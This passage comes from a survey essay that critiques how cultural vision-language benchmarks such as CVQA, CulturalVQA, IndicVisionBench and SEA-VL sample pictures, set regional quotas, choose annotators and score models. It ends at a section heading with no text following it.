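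The highest score in that comparison was 69.6%, for Llama 3.2 11B. The comparison covers 31 of the 39 country-language pairs, and its setup differed from the original in other ways too. The mT0 version of mBLIP scored 37.5% there and about 31% in 2024, so gaps of a few points between papers mean little.

No leading model of 2026 seems to have a published CVQA score. The nearest evidence comes from a single country. *PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 tasks about Poland and the Polish language, 300 of them with pictures. Models answer in their own words, and a program checks whether the answer contains the required terms.

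| Model | History and culture | Contemporary life | Geography and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 79% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 40% | 53% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 22% | 23% | 31% |

With 100 questions in each category, every figure has a chance error of about four points. Google's best model still gained more than ten points in one generation, without multiple-choice options. GPT-4o's 75.4% is probably well below what current models would score on CVQA. The gap is hard to estimate from PUMA, because Poland is a large European country with much more about it online than Mongolia.

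### Why the scores can't rank countries

LLaVA got 60.7% of the Brazilian questions right in English and 40% of the Mongolian ones. Romero and colleagues warn against concluding that the model knows Brazil better, because each team wrote its own questions. Some teams mostly asked what a thing was, while others asked for deeper knowledge.

Suppose a model answers 80% of simple naming questions and 50% of harder ones correctly, wherever the picture comes from. If naming questions made up 80% of one team's set, the model would score 74% on it. If they made up 30% of another team's set, it would score 59%. The 15-point gap would come entirely from the mix of questions each team wrote.

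Each country's score is also less precise than it would be if every question had a different writer. The formula that discounts several pictures from one Dollar Street home, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, also applies to several questions from one person. Annotators wrote about 136 questions each on average. If ρ were 0.05, the value assumed for Dollar Street, the 266 questions in an average pair would give about as much information as 34 independent ones. The chance error would then be nearly 9 points instead of 3.

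Romero and colleagues also acknowledge that CVQA has no English-centric baseline. No team came from the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia, and Ireland appears only through Irish. It is therefore unclear whether LLaVA did badly because the questions were about unfamiliar countries or because they would be hard about any country. It might have done just as badly on questions about minor-league baseball teams and the regional dishes of Ohio.

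### CulturalVQA: eleven countries, five of them African-Islamic

Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) included that baseline in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*. Their benchmark, CulturalVQA, has 2,378 questions about 11 countries, including the United States and Canada. They chose the countries to cover the cultural groups of the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Five of the 11 belong to its African-Islamic group, which they deliberately over-represented because such countries are scarce in other datasets.

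An earlier project had extracted 1.1 million statements about cultures from English-language web pages, and Awal and colleagues collected the pictures on those pages. They used CLIP to remove pictures that matched the statements poorly, and annotators discarded another 19.64% as irrelevant or unfamiliar.

Awal and colleagues argue that using CLIP as a filter brought little risk of a Western bias because the pool was already about culture. That seems too confident, since CLIP did worst on African photographs in GeoDE and could also reject good African pictures more often. They report the filter's precision (92%) and recall (96%) only for all regions together, which could hide failures in one region. They also acknowledge that relying on English-language pages is a limitation, because those pages mostly cover popular things from well-documented cultures.

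The first version of CulturalVQA used questions written by GPT-4. When GPT-4 then answered over 90% of the questions for countries such as India, Germany and Poland, the team found that the questions needed only a rough understanding of the picture, so they had people write them instead. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which supplied workers for COCO and ObjectNet, had almost no active annotators outside the United States, Canada, India and Brazil. Awal and colleagues found annotators from other countries through Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

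Up to five annotators typed a short answer to each question, and GPT-4 then judged whether a model's answer matched theirs. Its judgments agreed with people's between 73% and 79% of the time, depending on the model, so many of them may be wrong.

| Country | GPT-4o | InternVL 1.5 (open model) |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 76.4% | 52.5% |
| Canada | 72.0% | 67.5% |
| India | 69.7% | 53.9% |
| United States | 66.8% | 71.4% |
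| China | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Germany | 61.5% | 48.7% |
| Turkey | 59.9% | 41.4% |
| Iran | 57.4% | 30.4% |
| Ethiopia | 56.4% | 26.6% |
| Rwanda | 46.4% | 28.7% |
| Nigeria | 43.3% | 33.9% |
| Average | 61.4% | 46.2% |

The choice of countries affects the result. InternVL scored higher than GPT-4o on American questions, though the difference could be chance, and 30 points lower on Ethiopian ones. The average counts each country equally, so the African-Islamic group has 45% of the weight. Weighting the six cultural groups equally would raise GPT-4o's average to 65.8%.

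Some of the country scores are very imprecise. Every German score that Awal and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/39, which suggests that they come from only 39 questions. The sampling error would then be about eight points.

CulturalVQA also partly corrects for differences in question difficulty by comparing models with local people. For questions with at least three answers, Awal and colleagues marked each person's answer against the others'. People from Iran matched one another more than 80% of the time, and people from Rwanda only 56%. GPT-4o's raw score was 11 points higher for Iran than for Rwanda, but relative to local people it did worse in Iran, where it trailed them by more than 20 points, compared with about 10 in Rwanda.

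Agreement was low in Rwanda and Nigeria partly because people within each country differ, which suggests that countries are a rough stand-in for cultures. When asked what people in a Nigerian picture were beating, annotators answered with a Yoruba word, an Igbo word and "drums". Poor questions also lowered agreement. Three Rwandans named three different districts when asked where the crops in a picture mostly grow.

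### Dropping questions that models can answer blind

With enough background knowledge about a country, a model may be able to guess an answer without using the picture. CVQA relied on annotators and checkers to prevent this. Awal and colleagues tested for it by giving GPT-4 the questions alone, then with the country's name, then with labels that Google's image search had attached to the picture. GPT-4 did much better with the picture.

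*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) presents M2CQA, a benchmark covering 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The team found pictures through Google image searches planned around 12 broad categories, including markets, household objects, transport, religion and historic sites. GPT-4.1 then wrote a question with three options for each picture. The team tested the questions on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without showing them the pictures, and discarded every question that both models got right.

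This filter is meant to remove questions that don't test vision, whereas WorldVQA's removed questions that models answered correctly with the picture. It is rough, however. If the text gives no clue, two models guessing independently among three options will both be right about 11% of the time, so the filter discards that share of good questions. If one model can work out the answer from the text and the other has to guess, the filter keeps the question two times out of three.

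The filter probably also removes typical scenes. Suppose the question is what drink is on a table in a Moroccan café. A model that isn't shown the picture will choose mint tea and usually be right, so the filter drops the pictures of mint tea and keeps the one of orange juice. The remaining pictures are a better test of whether a model uses the image, but they are less representative of Moroccan cafés.

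Mousi and colleagues turned each surviving question into one true and two false statements and had models judge the statements separately. For a picture of a dagger, the true statement is that it shows a traditional khanjar, and the false ones are that it shows a ceremonial sword and that it shows a hunting knife. They then measured how often a model that accepted the true statement also accepted at least one false one. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

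| Model | Language | Accepts the true statement | Of those, also accepts a false one | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | English | 93% | 10% | 84% |
| | Arabic dialects | 88% | 17% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | English | 94% | 19% | 76% |
| | Arabic dialects | 93% | 32% | 63% |
| Fanar-Oryx | English | 94% | 12% | 83% |
| | Arabic dialects | 71% | 15% | 60% |
| AIN | English | 93% | 14% | 80% |
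| | Arabic dialects | 97% | 79% | 20% |

AIN, a model specialised in Arabic, scores very well on true statements in dialect, but it also labels most of the false ones as true. Some of the overall drop in performance from English to the dialects may come from the wording, because GPT-4.1 translated the dialect statements and no native speaker wrote them.

Cultural knowledge can even interfere with a model's visual judgment. According to one statement, star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and visible in a dish of biryani. When Qwen3-VL answered immediately, it correctly judged the statement true. When it had to reason first, it identified the star anise, classed the spice as more typical of South and East Asia, and answered "false". The example is a little unfair, since half of the statement is about cooking habits.

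Two people checked each item in a sample of 15% of the benchmark. They agreed almost perfectly about whether a statement needed the picture, but only 78% of the time about whether the picture supported it. The near-perfect agreement is weak evidence that the filter worked, because the wording of a statement about "the weapon in the image" makes it need the picture, even if the answer is easy to guess without looking.

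### Ordinary life in the same places

CVQA's guidelines call for local dishes and unique tools, and its checkers treated a question without cultural content as a mistake. These rules select culture-specific items, meaning objects, dishes, customs and places chosen because they distinguish one culture. A picture of an electric kettle in a flat in Ulaanbaatar or a queue at a Nairobi bus stop would be unlikely to qualify. Even the plant category, which is meant for species common in the region, has the rafflesia, a famous but rare flower, as its Malaysian example.

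CulturalVQA had a stricter rule, requiring annotators to write questions that people from their own culture would find easy and outsiders couldn't answer. Anything that several countries share tends to fail that test, so a custom that is normal in ten countries may not appear in the questions for any of them. The benchmark therefore exaggerates the differences between places, and probably the differences in model accuracy too.

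Suppose that 80% of what people see in two countries is shared and 20% is specific to each. A model recognises 88% of the shared things and 70% of the specific ones in the first country, and 85% and 45% in the second. The gap between the countries is 25 points on culture-specific items, but only about 7 points on everything people see (84.4% against 77.0%).

*MaXM* (Changpinyo, Xue and colleagues, 2022) makes the opposite choice. For each of seven languages, it uses 100 Open Images photographs taken where that language is spoken. Software turned captions of the pictures into questions, and native speakers corrected them. About a fifth of the 2,142 questions begin with "is", and many others are about number or colour. Somebody from anywhere could answer most of the questions, even though the pictures come from places such as Thailand and Romania.

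Models can rank differently on tests of special and ordinary content. In the comparison by Nyandwi and colleagues, Llama 3.2 11B scored 69.6% on CVQA and their own model scored 59.1%, but on MaXM their model led by 53.9% to 43.9%. The benchmarks also differ in languages and answer format, so the choice of content can't account for the whole reversal.

The best argument for culture-specific items is that only local people can supply them. A translated Western benchmark can test kettles in any language, but it will never contain puto bumbong, a rice cake that Filipinos eat at Christmas. Many of these items are also ordinary to local people. A benchmark maker in Montreal might call injera culture-specific, but someone in Addis Ababa eats it for lunch and would reasonably expect an assistant to know what it is.

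Questions that are easy for locals are mostly ones that visitors would ask, since a person who knows the name of a dish has little reason to ask for it. A Filipino cook is more likely to want to know whether the rice cake looks done, and answering that takes ordinary vision in a Filipino kitchen. CVQA's scores are weak evidence of whether a model can do this.

*BLEnD-Vis* (2025) comes closer to daily life by adding pictures to BLEnD, a text benchmark of everyday knowledge in many cultures. But the pictures are generated, so they show how an image model depicts daily life in a place.

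A simple change to CVQA would cover both kinds of content. Annotators already write up to three questions per picture, and the guidelines could require one that needs local knowledge and one that a careful viewer from anywhere could answer. One of CVQA's Korean examples already pairs a question about the name of a cooking bowl (a dolsot) with one about its material (stone). A model that gets only the material right lacks the bowl's name, while one that gets both wrong may not be seeing the bowl properly. Picture selection needs a similar rule, such as asking each annotator for photographs of the last meal they ate and of a dish that represents their country.

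## IndicVisionBench and the dispute over treating countries as cultures

CVQA set a minimum number of questions for each country-language pair, and WorldVQA capped the share of names from China. Under either rule, every picture from a country could come from its capital. *IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025) set quotas within India. The team, most of whom work at the Indian AI company Krutrim, treated all 28 states and 8 union territories as stand-ins for cultural groups. Critics who draw on anthropology and linguistics object to measuring culture by country, and some of their objections apply to states too.

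### How the team filled its quotas

The team first asked volunteers, including some of the researchers, for pictures from their own devices. Reviewers discarded pictures that showed nothing specific to India and sorted the rest by state and by 13 topics, including food, festivals, heritage, sports and notable figures. Only 615 pictures were left, and several states and topics had too few.

Cultural experts then searched Google for openly licensed pictures, using queries such as "Music in Nagaland" and aiming for about 100 per state or territory. They added 3,502, bringing the total to 4,117. Of these, 320 relate to India as a whole rather than a particular state.

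Most states have between 90 and 140 pictures, but Karnataka has 242. Krutrim is based in Bangalore, the capital of Karnataka, so many of the volunteers probably lived there. The collectors' guidelines called for at least ten pictures of every topic in every state, which comes to 130 per state. Only Delhi, Karnataka, Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu have that many, so the other 32 must be short on at least one topic. Heritage, religion and architecture together account for 35% of the questions, while an even split across topics would give them 23%.

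As with GeoDE's regions, a score for India as a whole requires weighting the equal quotas by population, and the imbalance here is far larger. Lakshadweep, a group of islands with about 65,000 people at the 2011 census, has 101 pictures, while Uttar Pradesh, with about 200 million, has 129. In an unweighted average, each resident of Lakshadweep counts about 2,400 times as much as each resident of Uttar Pradesh.

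The guidelines excluded pictures with no clear tie to one state. That rule favours things that distinguish one state from the others, much as CulturalVQA's rule did for countries. Faraz and colleagues note that "traditional" is a dominant word across the topics.

### Six questions for each picture

People wrote keywords for each picture, and a vision-language model expanded them into a caption. Two Gemini models then wrote six questions with answers, which human reviewers corrected. Two questions need a short answer, one needs an answer of four to six lines, one is multiple-choice, one is true-or-false, and one contains a false assumption. The last kind might treat a picture of Pongal, a Tamil harvest festival, as a picture of Eid. To score well, the model being tested has to reject the false assumption. Annotators had instructions to word these questions confidently, so the phrasing gives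 no hint of the mistake.

The table gives the results for the English questions. The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers. The others give marks out of ten, which GPT-4o assigned, and the short-answer column averages the marks for the two questions.

| Model | Multiple choice | True or false | Short answers | Long answer | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 95% | 8.5 | 9.3 | 5.8 |
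| GPT-4o | 90% | 91% | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87% | 92% | 7.9 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87% | 88% | 7.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Pangea | 85% | 37% | 6.8 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Chitrarth-1 | 81% | 68% | 6.3 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| PALO | 72% | 43% | 5.7 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| Maya | 69% | 71% | 5.3 | 7.0 | 0.2 |

Questions with false assumptions separate the models best. Chitrarth-1, which Krutrim built for Indian languages, got 81% of the multiple-choice questions right but almost never rejected a false assumption. A model can often pick the right name from a list without knowing the subject well enough to contradict the person asking. Pangea and PALO scored below chance on the true-or-false questions, so something other than ignorance of India must have lowered their scores, perhaps the requirement to answer in one word.

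The long answers are a weaker test, because models can do well on them without the picture. Faraz and colleagues ran some of the questions with and without it. On the Hindi versions, removing the picture lowered Gemini's score for long answers only from 9.1 to 8.2, but lowered its score on one of the short questions from 8.3 to 4.8. Either the long questions reveal much of the answer or GPT-4o marks fluent general knowledge generously.

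Gemini's lead may also be inflated because Gemini models wrote the questions. Reviewers could correct wrong answers, but they were less likely to notice a bias toward topics Gemini handles well. The advantage could be largest on questions that contain false assumptions, since a model is well placed to detect errors like those it or an earlier version would generate.

### Results by language, region and topic

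To compare languages, IndicVisionBench translated the questions for 106 pictures into ten Indian languages. GPT-4o's score on one of the short questions fell from 7.6 in English to 7.1 in Hindi, 5.5 in Tamil and 4.8 in Odia, the main language of the state of Odisha. Gemini's fell only from 8.2 in English to 7.7 in Odia. The pictures and questions are the same, so GPT-4o's drop must come from the language.

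Faraz and colleagues also grouped the states by main language and compared results on the pictures from each group. Gemini did worst on pictures from Odisha, whatever the language of the question. Asking in the local language gave no consistent advantage, and English usually worked best. But this comparison seems to use only the 106 translated pictures. If the team spread them evenly over the states, about three came from Odisha, and three difficult photographs would be enough to produce the result.

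GPT-4o also scored differently on the small set, averaging 1.1 on false assumptions over its 106 pictures and 3.0 over the full English set. The benchmark has 116 pictures from Odisha, all with English questions. Publishing the English scores for each state would show much more reliably which states models know least about.

By topic, Gemini did about equally well on all 13, while the weaker models were more uneven.

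### Four ideas of culture and six faults

The main critique of this kind of benchmark comes from AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*. They chose 20 benchmarks by hand, nearly all of them text-only, and read them closely for what each treats as culture. They found four ideas:

- Culture as knowledge means facts that a model can recall, such as dishes and festivals.
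- Culture as preference means shared attitudes, usually measured with surveys.
- Culture as dynamics means what people do in particular situations, for instance how they tell a story or show emotion.
- Culture as bias means the stereotypes that turn up in a model's answers.

Most of the benchmarks reviewed treat culture as knowledge or preference, and IndicVisionBench, CVQA and WorldVQA all treat it as knowledge. Anthropologists, however, now mostly study culture as something people in a group argue over and change, so no list of facts can sum it up.

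AlKhamissi and colleagues also describe six recurring faults. Their table lists 21 benchmarks, although they give the number as 20 in the text. The last column below is an assessment of what IndicVisionBench's quotas do about each fault.

| Fault | Benchmarks with it | Do state quotas help? |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing on websites with mostly Western, urban users | 20 | A little |
| Letting a few annotators stand for a people | 16 | No |
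| Reducing moral judgement to survey scales | 7 | The questions don't ask for moral judgements |
| Treating a country as a culture | 6 | Partly |
| Assuming that a group agrees | 6 | No |
| Removing the context of a question | 4 | No, though a picture supplies some |

These counts are rough. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise BBQ, a test for stereotypes, for removing context, but don't mark it with that fault in their table. They also don't mark NormAd as treating countries as cultures, although it tests etiquette separately for each of 75 countries, so their count of six for that fault is probably too low. Even so, by their count, the choice of annotators is a more widespread problem than the choice of countries.

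*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) found similar complaints in the limitations listed by 57 papers on language technology and culture. Of these papers, 36% used nationality to distinguish cultures, 40% acknowledged covering too few cultures, and 28% said their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group.

### What quotas by state repair

State quotas prevent the crudest form of treating a country as one culture, in which a few big cities stand for all of India. But states are diverse too, so the same problem arises within them. Nearly a quarter of the people in Odisha belong to officially recognised tribes, yet all 116 pictures from the state could satisfy the guidelines without showing any of them. If a model were right about 80% of pictures from the rest of the state and 40% of pictures from tribal communities, its true average for Odisha would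 be about 71%. Its score on a set with no tribal pictures would be 80%.

Languages also cross state borders, and the quotas don't cover them. The benchmark's ten Indian languages don't include Assamese, Manipuri or Mizo, so Mizoram has 78 pictures but no questions in the language most people there speak.

The second round of collecting brought back some of the problem with using pictures from websites. Pictures from volunteers' phones may show things that nobody would think to post, but they make up only 15% of the total. A search for "Traditional sports in Kerala" finds pictures that somebody has already labelled as typical of Kerala. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman make a related argument that benchmarks built from what people write about cultures mainly measure whether a model knows the stereotypes, because such writing mostly records widely held beliefs. Some people in the American Midwest do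 call a fizzy drink "pop", but the belief that Midwesterners say "pop" can outlast the habit. They give the example of Pittsburgh, which is still known as a working-class industrial city although many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

The same reasoning applies to labelled pictures, even though IndicVisionBench's guidelines, like CVQA's, tell collectors to avoid stereotypes.

Quotas for pictures also do nothing to make annotators representative, and some vision benchmarks have relied on small groups of similar people. For *CultureVLM* (2025), ten hired annotators aged 20 to 36, all with degrees, checked questions about more than 100 countries with the help of web searches. For *VideoNorms* (2025), which tests models on social norms in video, three Americans and three Chinese people labelled the data. All six were between 25 and 29, had a bachelor's degree, and described themselves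 as monolingual and monocultural.

Choosing annotators by country can even reduce variety. For *NormViz* (2026), a benchmark of paired pictures, the team recruited people online from the country in question and, where it thought this applied, from the matching ethnic group, such as East Asian for China. Such a filter could exclude Uyghurs, who are Chinese citizens. Setting quotas for annotators by age, schooling and region within each country would cost little compared with collecting the pictures.

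In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) examined 35 papers on culture and images and concluded that datasets often reduce culture to naming things. Their example is a CVQA picture of a Filipino rice cake. Its questions cover what the cake is called and when people sell it, but not whether it has a religious meaning, who usually makes it, or whether it comes from a home kitchen or a street stall. Those questions would test more than naming, but they would be harder to mark, because "Who usually makes this dish?" invites a stereotype and two Filipinos could reasonably give different answers.

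### Dishes from two countries in one picture

Benchmarks that count by country or state assign each picture to one place, which is awkward when a picture mixes cultures, such as one of a ramen shop near the Eiffel Tower. *World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how models deal with mixed scenes. Its benchmark, CultureMix, has about 23,000 images of 247 dishes from 30 countries. Image-editing models were used to show each dish alone, beside another dish, in front of a street or landmark, or with both. The tested models had to name the dish and the country most closely associated with it.

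All ten models did worse when something from another culture was in the picture. Accuracy fell by 1 to 8 points for naming the dish and by 1 to 14 points for naming its country. Backgrounds misled the models more than other dishes did. On average, 15% of the answers switched to the country of the added item and another 12% to a different country on the same continent. Adding an apple, a car, scissors or a teddy bear sometimes lowered accuracy about as much, so part of the drop comes from clutter.

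The pattern held in 100 real photographs of meals. Models did best when all the dishes came from one country, less well when they saw a single dish cropped from the photograph, and worst when the dishes came from different countries.

A model can often use the background to guess what food is in a picture, since a dumpling photographed in Warsaw is more likely to be a pieróg than a gyoza. When all the pictures in a set come from one place, such guesses can raise the score, so a high score may overstate how well the model recognises the food itself. IndicVisionBench could test for this by including dosas, a South Indian dish, photographed in Delhi canteens, but its rule about clear ties to one state discourages such pictures.

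However, CultureMix also relies on the assumption it tests. It assigns each dish one correct country, and Kim and colleagues write that a dish keeps its cultural identity wherever it appears. Many anthropologists would say that ramen in Paris has become partly French, and plenty of dishes could reasonably be assigned to more than one country.

### West Java and Indonesia

*BLEnD-Vis* allows a rough comparison between a country and one of its parts. It covers 16 regions, most of them countries, but also Assam in India, northern Nigeria and West Java in Indonesia. The team started from BLEnD's 500 text questions about everyday life and kept the 313 whose answers an image could show. An image generator made 4,916 pictures, one for each answer in each region. Each fact appears in three multiple-choice questions. In one, the model is given a region and picks the thing, such as a food that people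 eat there. In the other two, it picks the region, given either the thing's name or its picture.

Averaged over 12 models and the three forms, accuracy was 61.8% for Indonesia and 49.2% for West Java, so using the Indonesia score for West Java would overstate accuracy by 12.6 percentage points.

| Region | Asked for the thing | Asked for the region, from text | Asked for the region, from a picture |
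|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 52.8% | 59.0% | 73.5% |
| West Java | 44.2% | 44.3% | 59.3% |
| Gap | 8.7 points | 14.7 points | 14.2 points |

The gap may be larger in the last two columns because of how the questions work. If both places are among the options, a model that answers "Indonesia" for something from West Java loses the point, although West Java is in Indonesia. The first column avoids that problem because its options are things, not places, but it still has a gap of nearly nine points. So a national figure can hide a real difference, but its size depends on the question.

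The generated pictures are another source of doubt. Models were right 69.8% of the time with a picture and 52.0% when the question named the thing in text. The image generator's instructions included the region, so it may have added local scenery or clothing that revealed the answer. That seems likely, because the models in the CultureMix tests relied heavily on backgrounds. *BLEnD-Vis* compared the generated pictures with real ones that people had selected, and accuracy differed by only 1.7 points. But real photographs contain background clues too, so the comparison doesn't show whether models recognised the food or the background.

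### Agreement within two countries and not between them

A further problem is that questions of taste and judgement may have no single right answer. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOIR DIRE, a benchmark of 626 generated pictures of food, clothing and architecture, half with American subjects and half with Chinese ones. Each picture comes with an evaluative question that people answer on a scale from 1 to 5. For instance, a scene with convenience-store food suggests low quality to many Americans and fresh, reliable meals to many Chinese people.

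Five American and five Chinese annotators rated every picture. Agreement within each group was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. The two groups' ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12) and differed by 1.77 points on average. The groups did agree about which pictures were American and which were Chinese, so the difference didn't come from misreading the pictures.

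Much of the agreement within each country comes from the study's design, so these results support treating countries as groups less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues looked for subjects on which each country has a widely shared view, and chose the disputed items so that the two groups would disagree. With only five raters on each side, all of them familiar with both cultures, the study can't show whether a farmer in Gansu and a student in Shanghai would agree. It does show that some questions have different majority answers in different places, so a benchmark that averages the two groups would end up with a "correct" rating that neither group holds.

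The choice of raters also affects how models score. On the Chinese pictures, six models' ratings differed from the Chinese annotators' by 0.94 points on average and from the Americans' by 1.83. Models from both countries showed this pattern, and telling them to answer as an American didn't remove it. Part of the reason is that the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and the Chinese annotators rated these pictures higher than the Americans did. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a model's agreement with each group separately.

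The problem matters less for IndicVisionBench because most of its questions have factual answers. It could matter for the long answers, which GPT-4o grades partly on cultural appropriateness.

### The case for something countable

Measuring coverage requires units to count, and states are practical ones because they have names, borders and census figures. Faraz and colleagues sorted the first 615 pictures by state, which let them see which states had few pictures and look for more. AlKhamissi and colleagues partly accept this argument, writing that the nation "can remain analytically useful" as one layer among several.

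Statistics supports the reply more than the critics might expect, because the strata in a stratified sample don't have to be real cultures. If a benchmark sampled life in each state at random and weighted the states correctly, its estimate for India would be unbiased even if state borders had no cultural meaning. Badly chosen strata would only make the estimate less precise.

IndicVisionBench's quotas ensure that each state has pictures, but the pictures are not drawn at random, so they may not be representative of the state. Its score for Odisha measures performance on "pictures found by searching for Odisha", and calling it a score for "Odia culture" would overstate what the benchmark can offer.

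The reply also can't justify using only one stand-in for culture, but adding more quotas soon requires too many pictures. Ten pictures for every topic in every state would come to 4,680. Splitting each group into town and village, and again into three income levels, would raise the total to 28,080, nearly seven times what the team collected. Recording these details for the pictures the team already has would take far less work. Readers could then check whether accuracy varies more within states than between them. If it does, the next version could base its quotas on something other than state.

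The right grouping depends on what the benchmark is for. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman suggest that most of this work would be better aimed at localisation, which means adapting a particular product to a particular set of users. Developers would then have to say who the users are and what they need. They point out that for a health chatbot, users' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality. The makers of a recipe app for India might do better to sort their pictures by staple grain than by state, since the rice-eating and wheat-eating areas each span many states.

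## How written guidelines state what a benchmark covers

Benchmark makers can state whom and what a score is for in two kinds of document. Annotation guidelines are instructions for the people who collect images, write questions or label answers, so they affect what goes into the benchmark. Documentation, usually a paper or form published with the data, is for people who use the scores. The table compares what the makers of ten benchmarks wrote in either kind of document. "Unstated" marks a choice for which they gave no rule.

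| Benchmark | Target population | Sampling frame | Rule for commonness | Regional quota | Granularity | Difficulty filter | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Object categories in general | Flickr searches for pairs of objects and for scenes | Researchers' votes, and 5,000 examples within reach | None | Everyday names ("dog") | None | Mechanical Turk workers |
| LVIS | Natural images in general | COCO's photographs and a list of 8,800 nouns | Number of training images with the object | None | Mostly everyday names | None | Several per image, choosing from the list |
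| Common-O | Unstated | Objects four researchers had to hand, and a digital catalogue | Unstated | None | As fine as gold or silver jigger | None | Four of the researchers |
| WorldVQA | "Encyclopedic knowledge" | Moonshot's word lists, contents unstated | A wide spread, no numbers | At most 50% Chinese names per category | Exact names ("Bichon Frise") | Drops what five models all got right | Ten people |
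| ImageNet-V2 | Photographs that ImageNet's makers would have accepted | Flickr uploads from a similar period | ImageNet's classes | None | ImageNet's class names | None, but a rule on workers' votes | At least ten Mechanical Turk workers per photograph |
| ObjectNet | Unstated | Belongings of nearly 6,000 workers | Household objects that enough workers owned | None | 313 class names | None | Mechanical Turk workers |
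| Dollar Street | Everyday life at different incomes | Homes that photographers visited | A list of household things | No fixed shares | The object's function | None | Visiting photographers |
| GeoDE | Six regions | Appen workers with phones | Unstated | Equal numbers per region | Local variants merged ("religious building") | On classes only: favours those that simple models got wrong in a new region | Over 4,500 Appen workers |
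| CVQA | Cultures of 30 countries | Annotators' own photographs and a few open sites | Unstated | At least 200 questions per country-language pair | The question must fix the level ("in which city") | None | 76 fluent speakers |
| IndicVisionBench | India's states and territories | Volunteers' phones, then Google searches | Unstated | About 100 pictures per state | For open answers, up to GPT-4o as judge | None | Volunteers, cultural experts and reviewers |

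None of the ten benchmarks in the table has a number for both commonness and region. COCO and LVIS count examples of each object but do not account for where the photographs came from. GeoDE, CVQA and IndicVisionBench set numbers for each place but do not measure how common a thing is there. So none of them can show how a model's accuracy on ordinary things in one region compares with its accuracy on unusual things there.

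Most of the target populations are also defined too loosely for anyone to draw a second sample from them. ImageNet-V2 is the exception, because its makers repeated a known procedure.

The category definitions in CVQA's guidelines call for common landmarks, common jobs and plants "commonly found in the region", and also for "unique/local tools". They include no criteria for judging what is common or unique, so two annotators from the same town could follow them faithfully and come back with very different pictures.

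### The SEA-VL instructions

In *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether extra training had made a model better at Southeast Asian subjects. They took pictures from SEA-VL, an earlier crowdsourced collection from the region, and had native speakers write roughly 1,100 questions in nine official languages. Two other native speakers reviewed each question, so three people saw every item, one more than in CVQA.

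The instructions required each question to be about something visible in the picture and to go beyond low-level perception to something culturally salient, such as traditional dress, local food, religious practice, architecture or a social activity. Each question also had to be clear, grammatical, right for the context and answerable from the picture alone. The instructions ruled out five kinds of question.

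| Forbidden | Example in the instructions | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Overly generic questions | "What is this?", "What color is the shirt?" | No colour questions, and no naming without a hint about the kind of thing |
| Facts without cultural grounding | "How many people are in the image?" | No plain counting |
| Questions the picture can't answer | "What is her name?" | Less guesswork about strangers |
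| Questions that don't reflect Southeast Asia, unless justified | None given | Few ordinary objects from Southeast Asian homes |
| Questions that don't need the picture | None given | Fewer points for stored facts alone |

The bans on unanswerable questions and on questions that don't need the picture remove faulty items. The other three bans narrow the subject of the test, probably because native speakers of Khmer who will write questions are hard to find, and their time is better spent on questions that not everyone could write, unlike "How many people are in the image?"

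A wrong answer to a cultural question is hard to interpret without a plain question about the same picture, like the one about the stone bowl in CVQA. Suppose the cultural question requires a model both to read the picture correctly and to know a local fact. If the two are independent, a model that reads 90% of pictures correctly and knows 60% of the facts would score 54%, and so would a model that reads 60% correctly and knows 90% of the facts. Counting questions about the same pictures would tell the models apart, because the first would score about 90% and the second about 60%.

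The team's results suggest how much a regional test can miss. Native speakers rated one version of Google's Gemma 3, further trained on Southeast Asian data, slightly higher than the original on the regional side of the evaluation (2.23 against 2.09, where 3 is best). On the global side it scored far lower, 1.18 against 2.54. Its accuracy on CVQA's Southeast Asian questions, some of which are only about what people are doing, fell from 67.8% to 36.2%, though part of that fall may come from CVQA's multiple-choice format. A team with only the regional marks would have concluded that the training had worked. Cahyawijaya and colleagues avoided most of the damage by blending the new model with the original, weighted 10% to 90%.

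CVQA's looser guidelines are inconsistent about generic questions. They give "What is this" as an acceptable example but later list it among the questions that need improving because it is too vague.

The two sets of guidelines also have similar-sounding rules about how a question should depend on its picture, but SEA-VL's is stricter. CVQA requires that nobody be able to answer a question without the picture, and SEA-VL also requires that the picture be sufficient to answer it. Read strictly, this excludes one of CVQA's model questions, about when Filipinos usually sell a certain rice cake, because nothing in the picture shows that the answer is Christmas. It would also exclude asking for the cake's name, which the picture doesn't show either. SEA-VL's writers can't have been that strict, or they could hardly have asked about food at all. Each of them must have decided how much local knowledge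 counts as being in the picture, without guidance from the instructions.

The instructions also have no rule on how common a subject should be. Cahyawijaya and colleagues count eleven countries in Southeast Asia, but the nine languages of the questions do not include Lao or either official language of East Timor.

### Writers copy the examples

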